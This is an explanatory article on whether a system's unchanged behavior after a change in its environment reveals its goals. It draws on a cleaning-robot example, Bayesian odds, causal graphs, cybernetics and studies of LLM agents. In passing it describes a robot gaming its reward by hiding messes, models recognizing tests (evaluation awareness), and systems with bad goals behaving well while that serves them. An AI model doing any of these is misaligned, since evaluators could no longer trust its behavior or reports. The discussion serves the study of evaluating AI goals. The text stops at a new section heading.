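# Behavioral invariance under environment change as evidence about an AI system's goals

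## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Behavioral invariance under environment change means that a system keeps behaving as it did before when its environment changes. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have treated such cases as evidence about whether a system has a goal and, if so, what the goal concerns. They disagree about how strong this evidence is.

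A cleaning robot watches the floor through a camera. It cleans while the camera shows dirt and stops when it shows none. On Monday the floor is clean, so the robot starts up, its camera shows no dirt, and it stops. On Tuesday, before the robot starts up, someone sweeps a pile of dirt under the rug. The rug lies as flat as it did on Monday, the camera delivers exactly the same picture, and the robot stops again. Did it want a clean floor and get fooled, want a clean camera image and get one, or want nothing and merely follow a rule that ties one kind of picture to one kind of movement?

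*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how AI systems can cause harm by accident, describes a similar robot. If that robot's designers reward it for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes or cover a mess with something it can't see through. In both versions, the difficulty is that the task concerns the state of a room, which the robot can check only through imperfect perception.

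### Input, environment, policy and goal

The robot's *input* is everything it receives and can base its behavior on, including camera frames, wheel readings, any text instructions, and any reward signal (the score that grades a system's conduct while it learns). Its *environment* is everything outside it that produces those inputs and that its actions affect, such as the floor, the rug, the dirt, and the person with the broom. Because wheel readings count as input, Tuesday's input would differ from Monday's if the dirt made a lump that the wheels registered, even if every camera frame matched.

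A *policy* is the rule that maps the system's history of inputs and actions to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. We write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the system takes action $a$ after history $h$. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler form $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, because its agent receives a complete map of the small grid it moves through. The cleaning robot has no such map, and its history can be the same for two different states of the floor.

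*Goal-directedness* is harder to define. A working definition is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about some outcome explains its behavior. Rival views interpret this definition differently, and those differences make up much of the disagreement.

A goal also has to be *about* something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses as "aboutness". The wish that a mosquito would go away, for example, is about the mosquito. We can find out what a desire is about by asking what would satisfy it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the desire has it. On Tuesday, the robot's goal is unsatisfied if it is a clean floor, whatever the camera shows, but fully satisfied if it is a camera image without dirt.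 A goal about the system's own inputs, such as the camera image, is a *proximal goal*; a goal about the state of the world that normally causes those inputs, such as the clean floor, is a *distal goal*. The robot behaves the same way on Tuesday whichever goal it has, even though only the proximal goal is satisfied.

Beliefs make it harder to infer goals from behavior. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to be a certain way, and people use both to predict what others will do. A robot that wants a clean floor will stop if it wrongly believes the floor is clean, and a robot that wants an image of a clean floor will stop if it rightly believes it has one. This problem is called *underdetermination*, which means that several goals, or combinations of goal and belief, fit the same behavior.

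A clean floor and a clean image are only two of the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it means to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. The robot, similarly, might want a clean floor, a clean floor by noon, or a pleased owner. Amodei and colleagues point out that for any objective about the world, there is a reward function defined only on the agent's actions and observations that is equivalent to optimizing that objective, though it is often too complicated to use. A sufficiently complicated proximal goal can therefore produce the same behavior as a distal one in every environment. When people contrast "wants a clean image" with "wants a clean floor", they have a simple image goal in mind, such as no dirt in the current frame.

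### Three ways to change the robot's world

Tuesday's change is an *undetected change*, meaning that it alters the environment without changing the robot's inputs. Because a policy depends only on the history, the robot's behavior cannot depend on which of the two floors it is on. A short proof makes this precise.

Suppose instead that on Wednesday the robot's camera is running while someone lifts the rug, shows the dirt and lays the rug back down. The current picture again shows a clean floor, but the recorded history now includes the dirt. This is a *disclosed change*, one the system can learn of before it acts, by being told or by experience. Here the candidate goals do favor different actions, at least if the robot can lift rugs and use what it recorded earlier. A robot whose goal is a clean floor has a reason to go back to the rug, while one with the simple image goal has no such reason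 and, if anything, has a reason to leave the rug where it is.

A *change before training* happens earlier still. The manufacturer trains the next robot in houses with rugs, some with dirt under them, which may produce a different policy, depending on what the trainers reward. If they lift the rugs and penalize the robot for any dirt they find, training favors policies that check under rugs. If the reward depends only on the camera image, dirt under a rug doesn't lower it, and the new policy may well match the old one.

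In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a change that matters only at this earlier stage. Someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat already on the wall does not adapt, but its designers would probably have built a different one if they had known about the alteration. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not.

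Much of the disagreement about goals comes from confusing these kinds of change. "It would have carried on even with dirt on the floor, so it doesn't care about the floor" describes an undetected change, while "It would have acted differently had it known" describes a disclosed one. Both can be true of the same robot at the same time. Technical vocabulary can also blur the distinction. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is chosen from interventions made after, and describe the first kind as ones the agent is aware of. That groups Wednesday's robot with the retrained robot. But Wednesday's robot doesn't need a new policy to act differently, because its old policy may already give a different action when fed a different history.

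### When an observation is evidence

Whether the robot's stopping supports one answer over another depends on probabilities. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this rule the weak likelihood principle. For example, a positive result on a medical test is no evidence of sickness if the test comes back positive for nine in ten sick patients and also for nine in ten healthy ones.

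Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the robot's goal is a clean floor, $C$ the hypothesis that its goal is a clean camera image, and $E$ what the observer sees the robot do. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid C)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(C)}$$

The last fraction is the odds between the two hypotheses before the observation, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The fraction in the middle is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", meaning that the observation changes the odds only through this ratio.

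Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thinks the floor goal is three times as probable as the image goal. On Tuesday the robot would stop under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. On Wednesday, after the rug has gone up and down in front of the camera, suppose a floor-goal robot would stop anyway one time in ten and an image-goal robot nine times in ten. If the robot stops, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, and the odds change from 3 to 1 in favor of the floor goal to 3 to 1 against it.

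The one-in-ten figure depends on background assumptions, especially that the robot can do something about rugs. Without an arm, the robot would be as likely to stop if it had the floor goal as if it had the image goal, so the ratio would return to 1. Arghal and colleagues point out more generally that an agent's consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

The third candidate, a robot that has no goal and follows a rule mapping pictures to movements, would also stop on Wednesday. So Wednesday's result is strong evidence against the floor goal but hardly helps distinguish an image goal from no goal. Distinguishing those two would take another experiment, such as giving the robot a new and easy way to get clean pictures without cleaning. The odds compare only the hypotheses someone has listed, and an unlisted one may explain the results better than any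 of them.

Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so a second independent Wednesday would bring the odds to 27 to 1 against the floor. But a robot with a fixed, non-random policy does the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs, so a hundred such runs provide no more evidence than one.

Tuesday's result is still weak evidence about what the robot can sense, as opposed to what its goal is. If the observer had suspected that the robot had a dust sensor that works through carpet, the robot's stopping would count against that suspicion.

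### The robot as a causal graph

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The robot's has four nodes:

- Dirt → Camera image → Action → Later dirt
- Dirt → Later dirt

The second line is there because dirt stays put unless the robot removes it. Each arrow comes from an equation that determines one variable from its direct causes and any chance factors. Dirt can take the values "none", "in view" and "under the rug". The equation for the image gives a clean picture when Dirt is "none" or "under the rug", and a picture with dirt when it is "in view".

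An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, to see what else changes. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant, written, for example, as $\mathrm{do}(\text{Dirt} = \text{under the rug})$. Starting from Monday's clean floor, that intervention changes Later dirt but not the image or the action. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens while dirt is in plain view is an intervention on the image. It changes the action, and through the action the later dirt, but not the dirt already there.

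The photograph also shows why intervening differs from observing. A clean picture from a working camera makes it more probable that the floor is clean, but taping a clean picture to the lens does not. Rajcic and Søgaard recount that this difference drove the move from purely probabilistic graphs to causal ones, since probabilities alone do not show whether a disease causes its symptoms or the other way round.

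The other two changes require new nodes in the graph. Wednesday's change requires a node for the earlier image of the lifted rug, with an arrow into Action. Retraining the robot requires a node for its policy. The training houses affect the policy, and the policy determines how Action depends on the image.

### Four views, and why evaluators care

One view, from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, is that a system has a goal if it shows *compensating behavior*, which means changing its actions after a disturbance to bring about the same outcome. Another view uses changes the system can't detect as the test. It holds that a system has a goal about its inputs if it carries on as before when the distant state of the world differs but its inputs are the same. A third view builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting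 a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that the strategy works. Kenton and colleagues defend a causal view, on which agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had other effects.

The answer matters to people who evaluate AI systems because they use the goal they attribute to a system to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) illustrates this with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the best move against the best replies, while the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the program with the table starts to lose. Assuming that each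 program is trying to win therefore gives the right prediction for the first and the wrong one for the second, although no number of ordinary games would have told them apart. The searching program receives the rules as an input, so for it the reversal is a disclosed change. If nobody had given it the new rules, it would have kept playing the old game and lost too.

Arghal and colleagues write that there is still no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. Behavior alone can mislead evaluators, since a system with a bad goal may behave well for as long as good behavior serves that goal. Evaluators nevertheless test agents by changing their environment. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes AGNI, a procedure that builds pairs of tasks for agents that work through a computer terminal. The second task in each pair has the same objective and can still be solved, but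 it breaks an assumption that the agent's earlier strategy depended on. Evaluators then check whether the agent revises its strategy. According to the paper, the results measure recovery from simple, curated changes and do not establish that an agent will adapt reliably in very long tasks or in open-ended use.

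## Why behavior under an undetected change cannot separate goals

It takes only a few lines of probability to prove that the cleaning robot would have stopped on Tuesday whatever it wanted.

### The proposition and its proof

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and gives probabilities for the next input. Dirt affects that function only by making some pictures more probable than others, and it does not affect the policy.

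Let $h_t = a_0 x_1 a_1 x_2 \ldots a_{t-1} x_t$ be the history after $t$ steps, where each $a$ is an action and each $x$ an input. Let $e$ and $e'$ be two environments, such as the clean floor and the floor with dirt under the rug, and let $P_e(h_t)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ running in $e$ produces $h_t$. The policy can *reach* $h_t$ in $e$ if this probability is above zero.

Suppose that $e$ and $e'$ give the same probabilities for the next input after every history $\pi$ can reach in $e$ and every action it might then take. Then $P_e(h_t) = P_{e'}(h_t)$ for every $t$ and every history $h_t$, so $\pi$ produces the same distribution of behavior in both environments.

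The proof goes by induction on time steps. At step 0 the history is empty and has probability 1 in both environments. Now suppose the environments agree on the probability of every history of length $t$, and take any history that is one step longer. Its probability in $e$ is

$$P_e(h_{t+1}) = P_e(h_t) \times \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \times e(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

and its probability in $e'$ is the same product with $e'$ in place of $e$. The first factor is equal in the two products by supposition, and the second is equal because the policy is the same. If either of them is zero, both products are zero. If neither is, then $\pi$ can reach $h_t$ and take action $a_t$, so the third factors are equal by assumption. The products therefore agree, and the same step carries the result to every later time.

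The proof makes no assumptions about goals. A goal may explain why a system has the policy it has, but it affects behavior only through that policy. So the result holds for a robot whose goal is a clean floor, one whose goal is a clean image, one that looks up each picture in a table and one that tosses a coin. These robots need not behave alike. The first might go over each patch twice and the second only once, and an observer could learn something from that difference, but the first would go over each patch twice on both days.

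The result concerns only behavior. It does not address the argument, made by some philosophers, that two systems could behave identically and still have thoughts about different things because their surroundings differ. The standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the stuff people call water is not H₂O. The proof also does not cover a change before training, because it holds $\pi$ fixed.

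Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove the same proposition for LLM agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Their experiments come close to testing it directly. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. One version has a single reservation under that name. Another has two, but the search tool returns only the first and gives no sign of the second. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 36 older agents went ahead in 80% of runs with one matching record and in 79% with a hidden second one. For three of the newest Claude and GPT models, the rates were 96% to 100% with one record and 93% to 100% with two.

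When the search result included a count of two matches, the older agents' rate of going ahead dropped to 54%, and when it listed both records, the rate was 20%. The newest models never went ahead in either case. The second record therefore strongly affected the agents' behavior once they could learn of it. While it stayed hidden, an agent trying to cancel the right reservation and one that only wanted to finish the task would both have continued as before.

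### The effect on the odds

Give $F$ (the floor goal) and $C$ (the image goal) even odds this time, and let each predict that the robot stops with probability 0.95 when it sees no dirt, the other 0.05 being, say, an extra lap. Someone hides dirt under the rug, and the robot stops. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{stop})}{P(C \mid \text{stop})} = \frac{0.95}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

and the odds are still even. Ten independent stops in a row would have a probability of about 0.60 under either hypothesis, and they would leave the odds even too.

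The proposition does not depend on the two predictions being equal at 0.95. Many policies could serve a floor goal, so under $F$ the observer spreads probability over them. Each of those policies behaves the same on Tuesday as it would on Monday, so their average does too. $F$ therefore makes the same prediction for the hidden dirt as for the clean floor, and so does $C$. If the predictions had been 0.95 and 0.80, a stop would have favored $F$ by about 1.2 to 1, whether or not there was dirt in the house. Running the robot once on each floor therefore gives an experimenter the same evidence as running it twice on the clean floor.

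Now suppose the robot has an arm and has seen the dirt under the rug, as on Wednesday. Let it lift the rug with probability 0.9 if it has the floor goal and 0.1 if it has the image goal. If it lifts the rug, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{lift})}{P(C \mid \text{lift})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{1} = 9$$

One observation has raised the odds of the floor goal from even to 9 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to 90%. These figures depend on guesses about what each kind of robot would do with a rug, but the hidden dirt provides no evidence about the goal whatever those guesses are.

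### Inputs that match only for a while, or only nearly

The proposition requires the inputs to match after every history the policy can reach, not just when the robot decides to stop. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) draws this distinction for environments whose state the agent cannot see directly. Two environments are *m-equivalent* if, under every policy, they give the same probabilities to histories through the first $m$ turns. They are *equivalent* if this is true for every $m$.

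The two floors might be m-equivalent for only an afternoon. Once some grit comes out from under the rug, or the owner finds the dirt and types a complaint, the inputs differ, and any robot's behavior may differ too. The induction holds only up to the last turn at which the inputs match. Momentary equality therefore supports a conclusion about what the system does now, but not about everything it will ever do, which would require lasting equality.

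Often the system's own behavior reveals the difference. When the robot stops, the dirt stays where it is and may appear in next week's pictures. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that goes left or right to find cheese. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse cannot adapt, but if the cheese stays in its new place, the mouse can learn this over repeated trials.

Armstrong's definition also covers every policy, whereas the proposition needs the inputs to match only along the histories that one policy reaches. For example, a robot that never touches rugs may forever receive the same inputs from a clean floor as from one with dirt hidden under a rug, but a robot that lifts rugs will not.

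If the inputs match nearly but not exactly, the probability of any behavior can change only slightly. *Indistinguishability of Random Systems* (Maurer, 2002) proves a bound that cryptographers use to compare a real cipher with an ideal one. If two systems behave alike until some event happens, the probability of any result an observer can get from interacting with them differs by at most the probability of that event. Here the robot is the observer and the two floors are the systems. Suppose the event is that a wheel catches the rug and folds it back, which happens in 2 runs out of 100. A robot that stops with probability 0.95 on the clean floor then stops with a probability between 0.93 and 0.97 on the dirty one. If one goal led to 0.97 and another to 0.93, a stop would favor the first goal by only 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04 to 1. But a failure to stop would favor the second by 0.07/0.03,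 more than 2 to 1, so rare behavior can still give some evidence about goals when a change is almost undetected.

The proposition also implies that if the robot behaves differently once the dirt is under the rug, and chance is not the reason, then either something about the dirt reached its inputs or the change altered the robot itself. The dirt might, for example, have affected the wheel readings when the experimenter had compared only the camera frames. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the search returned one record, whose identification number and other details could differ when a second record existed, so an agent could in principle have told the two versions apart. Similarly, a language model may recognize a test by a detail the test's designers overlooked, which is a form of evaluation awareness.

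Only repeated runs can rule out chance. A robot that stops with probability 0.95 will behave differently in two runs on the same floor about one time in ten. An experimenter needs around 140 runs on each floor to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in its stopping rate from 95% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. Zhao and colleagues ran each agent 80 times per condition. Every older agent's rate with a hidden second record stayed within 12.5 points of its rate with a single record, but with 80 runs, gaps of several points can easily arise by chance.

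More runs help show that behavior stayed the same, but they do not help separate goals that would produce the same behavior. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) bounds how well a tester can tell a tampered language model from a clean one by its outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event in a single trial. After $N$ independent trials, the gap between the tester's rate of correct alarms and rate of false alarms is at most $N\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap after 50 trials is at most 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the gap is zero for every $N$. This is the case when an observer watches two robots that have different goals but do the same thing with the same probability.

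### What an undetected change can still teach

An experimenter who is certain that a change cannot affect the system learns nothing by making it. Experimenters are usually uncertain, in which case the result is evidence about which cue the behavior depends on.

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) describes an imaginary case in which a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes. A small blob moves about on the floor below, and in over 90% of trials it ends up under the chute that the ball comes out of. The slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum chamber, and the front of the box closes soon after the ball starts to roll. In a new trial, a scientist waits until the box has closed and then switches on a magnetic field that sends the ball to the other chute. The blob goes to the chute that the ball would have come out of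 without the field.

Before that trial, the ball might have been pulling the blob along, or the blob might have sensed the ball's gravity through the walls. After the trial, it seems more likely that the blob used the direction in which the ball set off while the box was still open. McGregor and Chrisley write that for anyone inclined to credit the blob with false beliefs, this is "precisely the sort of evidence we would want to see". The result is good evidence that the blob doesn't just track the ball, but it is no evidence against a blob without beliefs that follows a fixed rule from starting angles to chutes, because that rule would have sent it to the same place. McGregor and Chrisley decline to say what their reasoning implies about beliefs or goals in the system itself.

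An experimenter who knows the cue can measure the harm that follows when it no longer predicts the outcome. Zhao and colleagues did this with a simulated retailer. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help, and the retailer's lookup tool returned only the first match. When the first match was the added customer, 13 older agents changed the wrong customer's records or used the wrong payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and the share of tasks they completed fell from 66% to 12%. Two of the newest models made these errors in about one conversation in five.

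The retailer can act on these figures without determining the agents' goals. Zhao and colleagues tried a lookup that returned an account only after the customer's street address matched. This ruled out changes to the wrong account and brought completion back to about 66%, at least for honest customers who know their own address.

Failures of this sort are weak evidence about the system's goal, because no goal could have prevented them. *TTSE* (2026), which presents a framework for systems that revise themselves while in use, includes a short proof. In it, a hidden condition takes one of two values with equal probability, only one action succeeds under each value, and that action differs between the two. Nothing the system observes indicates which value holds. A policy that takes the first action with probability $r$ and the second with probability $s$ then succeeds with probability $(r+s)/2$.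 Since $r+s$ cannot exceed 1, no policy succeeds more than half the time, whether it belongs to a robot whose goal is clean floors or one that chooses by tossing a coin.

### Should the robot have looked?

An obvious reply is that a robot that wanted a clean floor would have looked under the rug before stopping, rather than trusting the picture. This one didn't, so it probably doesn't care about the floor.

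That can be a good inference. Suppose a robot with the floor goal checks under rugs before it stops with probability 0.6, and a robot with the image goal does so with probability 0.05. If the robot doesn't check, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, which turns even odds into roughly 2.4 to 1 against the floor goal. But the robot decides whether to check before it receives any input that differs between the two floors, so by the proposition it is as likely to check on Monday as on Tuesday. Failing to check on Monday, with nothing under the rug, would therefore have been equally strong evidence, and the hidden dirt on Tuesday adds nothing to it. If the robot does check on Tuesday, it finds the dirt, and the change is no longer undetected.

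Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their agents. They added an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorize, and to ask if more than one record fits. For most agents, this cut how often they acted on a single record by more than 20 points. But when the second record was hidden, every agent's rate under this instruction stayed within 9 points between one record and two. The instruction made most agents more careful by about the same amount whether or not a second record existed.

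A robot's failure to search also proves less about its goal if searching takes a lot of time or effort, or if the robot thinks hidden dirt is unlikely. A robot with the floor goal that has lifted a thousand rugs and found nothing has good reason to stop lifting them. To tell it apart from a robot that never had that goal, an observer would have to let it find dirt under one rug and then watch what it does at the next.

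## The view that a goal shows itself in compensating behavior

An observer who lets the robot find dirt under one rug and then watches it at the next is checking whether it changes its action to serve the same end. William James thought such changes were a striking difference between living and lifeless things. His example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes at length, begins with iron filings that fly to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another route. Similarly, air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay lodged under its bottom, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds its way down around the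 rim and up to the air. James writes that Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary, whereas with the filings "the path is fixed; whether it reaches the end depends on ...".

Romeo and the filings both move in a straight line until a wall blocks them, so the straight line is no evidence of a goal. Suppose an experimenter then puts up five different walls, one after another. Suppose also that something trying to reach Juliet gets past each wall with probability 0.9, and something that isn't gets past each by luck with probability 0.1. Five successes then favor the goal by $(0.9/0.1)^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. This view is attractive mainly because few observations of behavior are so informative.

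Insensitivity to a change in the environment seems just as informative about a system's goals. When we explain an action by a goal, we say that the action happens because it leads to that goal. If the system would act the same way even when the action no longer led to the goal, the goal doesn't seem to explain the action.

### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) extended this idea to machines. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the difference between the current state and some other state.

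Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They admit that this definition is vague. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement has no final condition, whereas a target-seeking torpedo's movement does. The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, meaning that how far off target it is controls what it does next.

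A simple equation shows why feedback produces compensation. Let $e_t$ be the machine's distance from its target at step $t$, and let it correct a fraction $k$ of that error at each step. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d_t$$

where $d_t$ is anything that pushes the machine off course or moves the target. If $k = 0.5$, the error halves at every step once the disturbances stop. The designer doesn't have to foresee currents, collisions or a target that turns away, because the machine responds only to the error.

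A feedback system can correct only the error it measures, so it cannot compensate for a change it does not detect. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a frog that strikes at a fly too quickly for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. If the fly moves during the strike, the frog misses. They still class the strike as purposeful, though not as controlled by feedback. So even the founders of this view did not take every failure to compensate as a sign that there was no goal.

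Feedback can also increase the error. With $k = 2.5$, each correction overshoots, so an error of 1 meter becomes 1.5 meters on the other side, then 2.25 meters on the original side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine like this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

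### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, from 1961, worked these ideas into a general definition. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) summarizes the definition in terms of two properties. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it adjusts to stay on course when something would otherwise divert it.

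Nagel's version describes a system by the states of its parts. Suppose the system is in state $G$, and one part changes in a way that would take the system out of $G$ if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed toward $G$ if the other parts then change in ways that keep it in $G$ or return it to $G$. His standard example is the water in human blood, which stays near 90%. When someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. On Nagel's account, a system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of changes. A thermostat can compensate for an open window but not for a heater that someone has altered to cool the room.

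A marble in a bowl also meets this definition. It rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if nudged. The philosopher Richard Taylor had discussed a similar case, a pendulum that comes back to rest after a gust of wind, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, an early reply to the cyberneticians. To exclude these cases, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding that the relevant variables must be *orthogonal*, or independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

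For a small displacement $x$ in a round bowl of radius $R$, gravity pulls a marble of mass $m$ back toward the center with a force of about $mgx/R$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so choosing the displacement also sets the restoring force. Nagel contrasts this with the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because the two are linked only by how someone has connected the machine, not by a law of nature. On this view, a correction points to a goal only if the disturbance could have happened without the correction.

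It proved hard to say exactly which variables must be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings of the condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- If it asks for any two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the band's length changes with the temperature.
- If it asks for two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes.
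- If it asks that the response be independent of the disturbance, it excludes the marble but also the kidneys, since in a working system the response has to match the disturbance.

Nagel's final version exempts any match that the system itself produces. Bedau replies that the bowl also produces one, since the marble stops coming back if someone smashes the bowl.

One way to exclude the marble is to require negative feedback, since the marble has no sensor. Tugby suggests accepting instead that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Nagel had resisted this because the concept would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. As Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel assumed that he knew which things have goals, apart from a few problem cases, and he tested his definition against that list. Without such a list, it is hard to say whether the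 marble refutes the definition or is just its weakest instance. Either way, returning to one state after one kind of nudge is weak evidence of a goal, and overcoming many different obstacles is better evidence.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) presents the negative side of the argument through a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot repeatedly moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and measures the color of the image. If there is enough blue, it stops, fires at the blue part of the scene and moves on. An observer would say that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

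Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect, and does the same on every later visit. When someone fits a color-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow things. Alexander also imagines giving it a side module with human-level intelligence and teaching the module what a projector is. Even after the module understands, the robot still fires at the hologram, because its program has no instruction to do anything else. He concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", where maximizing utility means choosing whichever action best serves one's preferences. If its makers built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, only the makers had that goal.

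But a person who can't stand wasps will also swat at a convincing hologram of one, and nobody would infer that they don't mind wasps. The robot's first shot at the hologram is no better as evidence that it lacks the goal, and neither are its shots at yellow things, which look blue through the lens, because in both cases the robot hasn't detected the change.

The robot's behavior after the first shot is more informative. A real object would burn or break, but the hologram stays the same, and the robot's camera detects this. By the fifth swat, the person who hates wasps will have started looking for the trick. The robot receives the same kind of clue but never changes what it does. This failure to respond to a change it could detect is evidence against the claim that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

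Wei Dai replied to Alexander by describing a robot that behaves identically to Alexander's but does have preferences. It represents the world as a flat grid of colored cells, prefers that none be blue, and always predicts that a blue cell will change color when shot. It will fire at the hologram forever because nothing it sees corrects that prediction. No amount of watching the two robots would show which one has preferences. Alexander can say that his robot minimizes nothing only because he has stipulated its program. Nagel objected to defining goals by programs because observers usually can't see the programs, but Okasha replies that how people find out whether something has a goal is a different matter from what having a goal consists in.

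Alexander's conclusion also goes further than Nagel's definition would allow. If a blue object is a meter further left, the laser fires a meter further left, so the robot is plastic, over a small range, with respect to hitting whatever looks blue. Alexander anticipates such proposals and compares them to overfitting a curve. The comparison is fair for his own example, a goal of minimizing whatever currently looks blue "except in the case of holograms", but "hit what looks blue" is short and predicts every shot. A stronger reason to doubt that the robot has even this goal is that it never checks where its shots land. It aims as the frog does, with no feedback after firing, so if its laser drifted out of line, it would go on missing.

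### A rat, an ant and a cactus

A failure to compensate can have more than one cause. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions common arguments for expecting AI systems to seize power, separates two of them with the example of a laboratory rat. The rat has learned to take three steps to a lever when a note sounds, press the lever and get a food pellet. Now someone places it six steps away and sounds the note. It might take three steps and paw the air, or it might walk all six and press the lever. According to the essay, anyone who expects the six steps is treating the rat as an agent with a goal. (Psychologists have run related experiments on real rats, in which they change how much the animal values the food.)

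The essay separates two assumptions behind this expectation. *Internal coherence* means that, across some range of environments, the parts of the system push toward a single outcome. *Behavioral flexibility* is how well the system gets past obstacles to whatever it is directed at. Moving the rat back three steps mainly tests whether there is a stable outcome, while putting barriers in front of the lever tests how well the rat can reach it.

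A system can have one of these properties without the other. An ant infected with a certain parasite climbs to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may swallow it, completing the parasite's life cycle. But the ant still spends part of its time looking for food, so no single outcome explains what it does over a whole day. The cactus is the opposite case. Its spines help it survive by keeping animals off, but it grows them even in a greenhouse with no animals. The essay applies the most interesting sense of "goal" only to systems with both properties, and it predicts that training will give both to AI agents built on language models. Such an agent works toward helping the user when prompted, and if its code fails to run, it tries to fix the code. But the outcome it pursues depends on the prompt, so an agent that looks coherent within one conversation may pursue something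 quite different in the next.

Arghal and colleagues run tests of roughly this kind on a language-model agent, comparing its moves with the best possible ones as they vary the size of the grid and the obstacles in it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), goes beyond behavior and proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about one. A thermostat's dial setting is a plausible example of stored goal information. A marble in a bowl doesn't seem to have an equivalent, so requiring such a mechanism might separate the two cases, which orthogonality struggled to do.

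### Goals that nothing ever reaches

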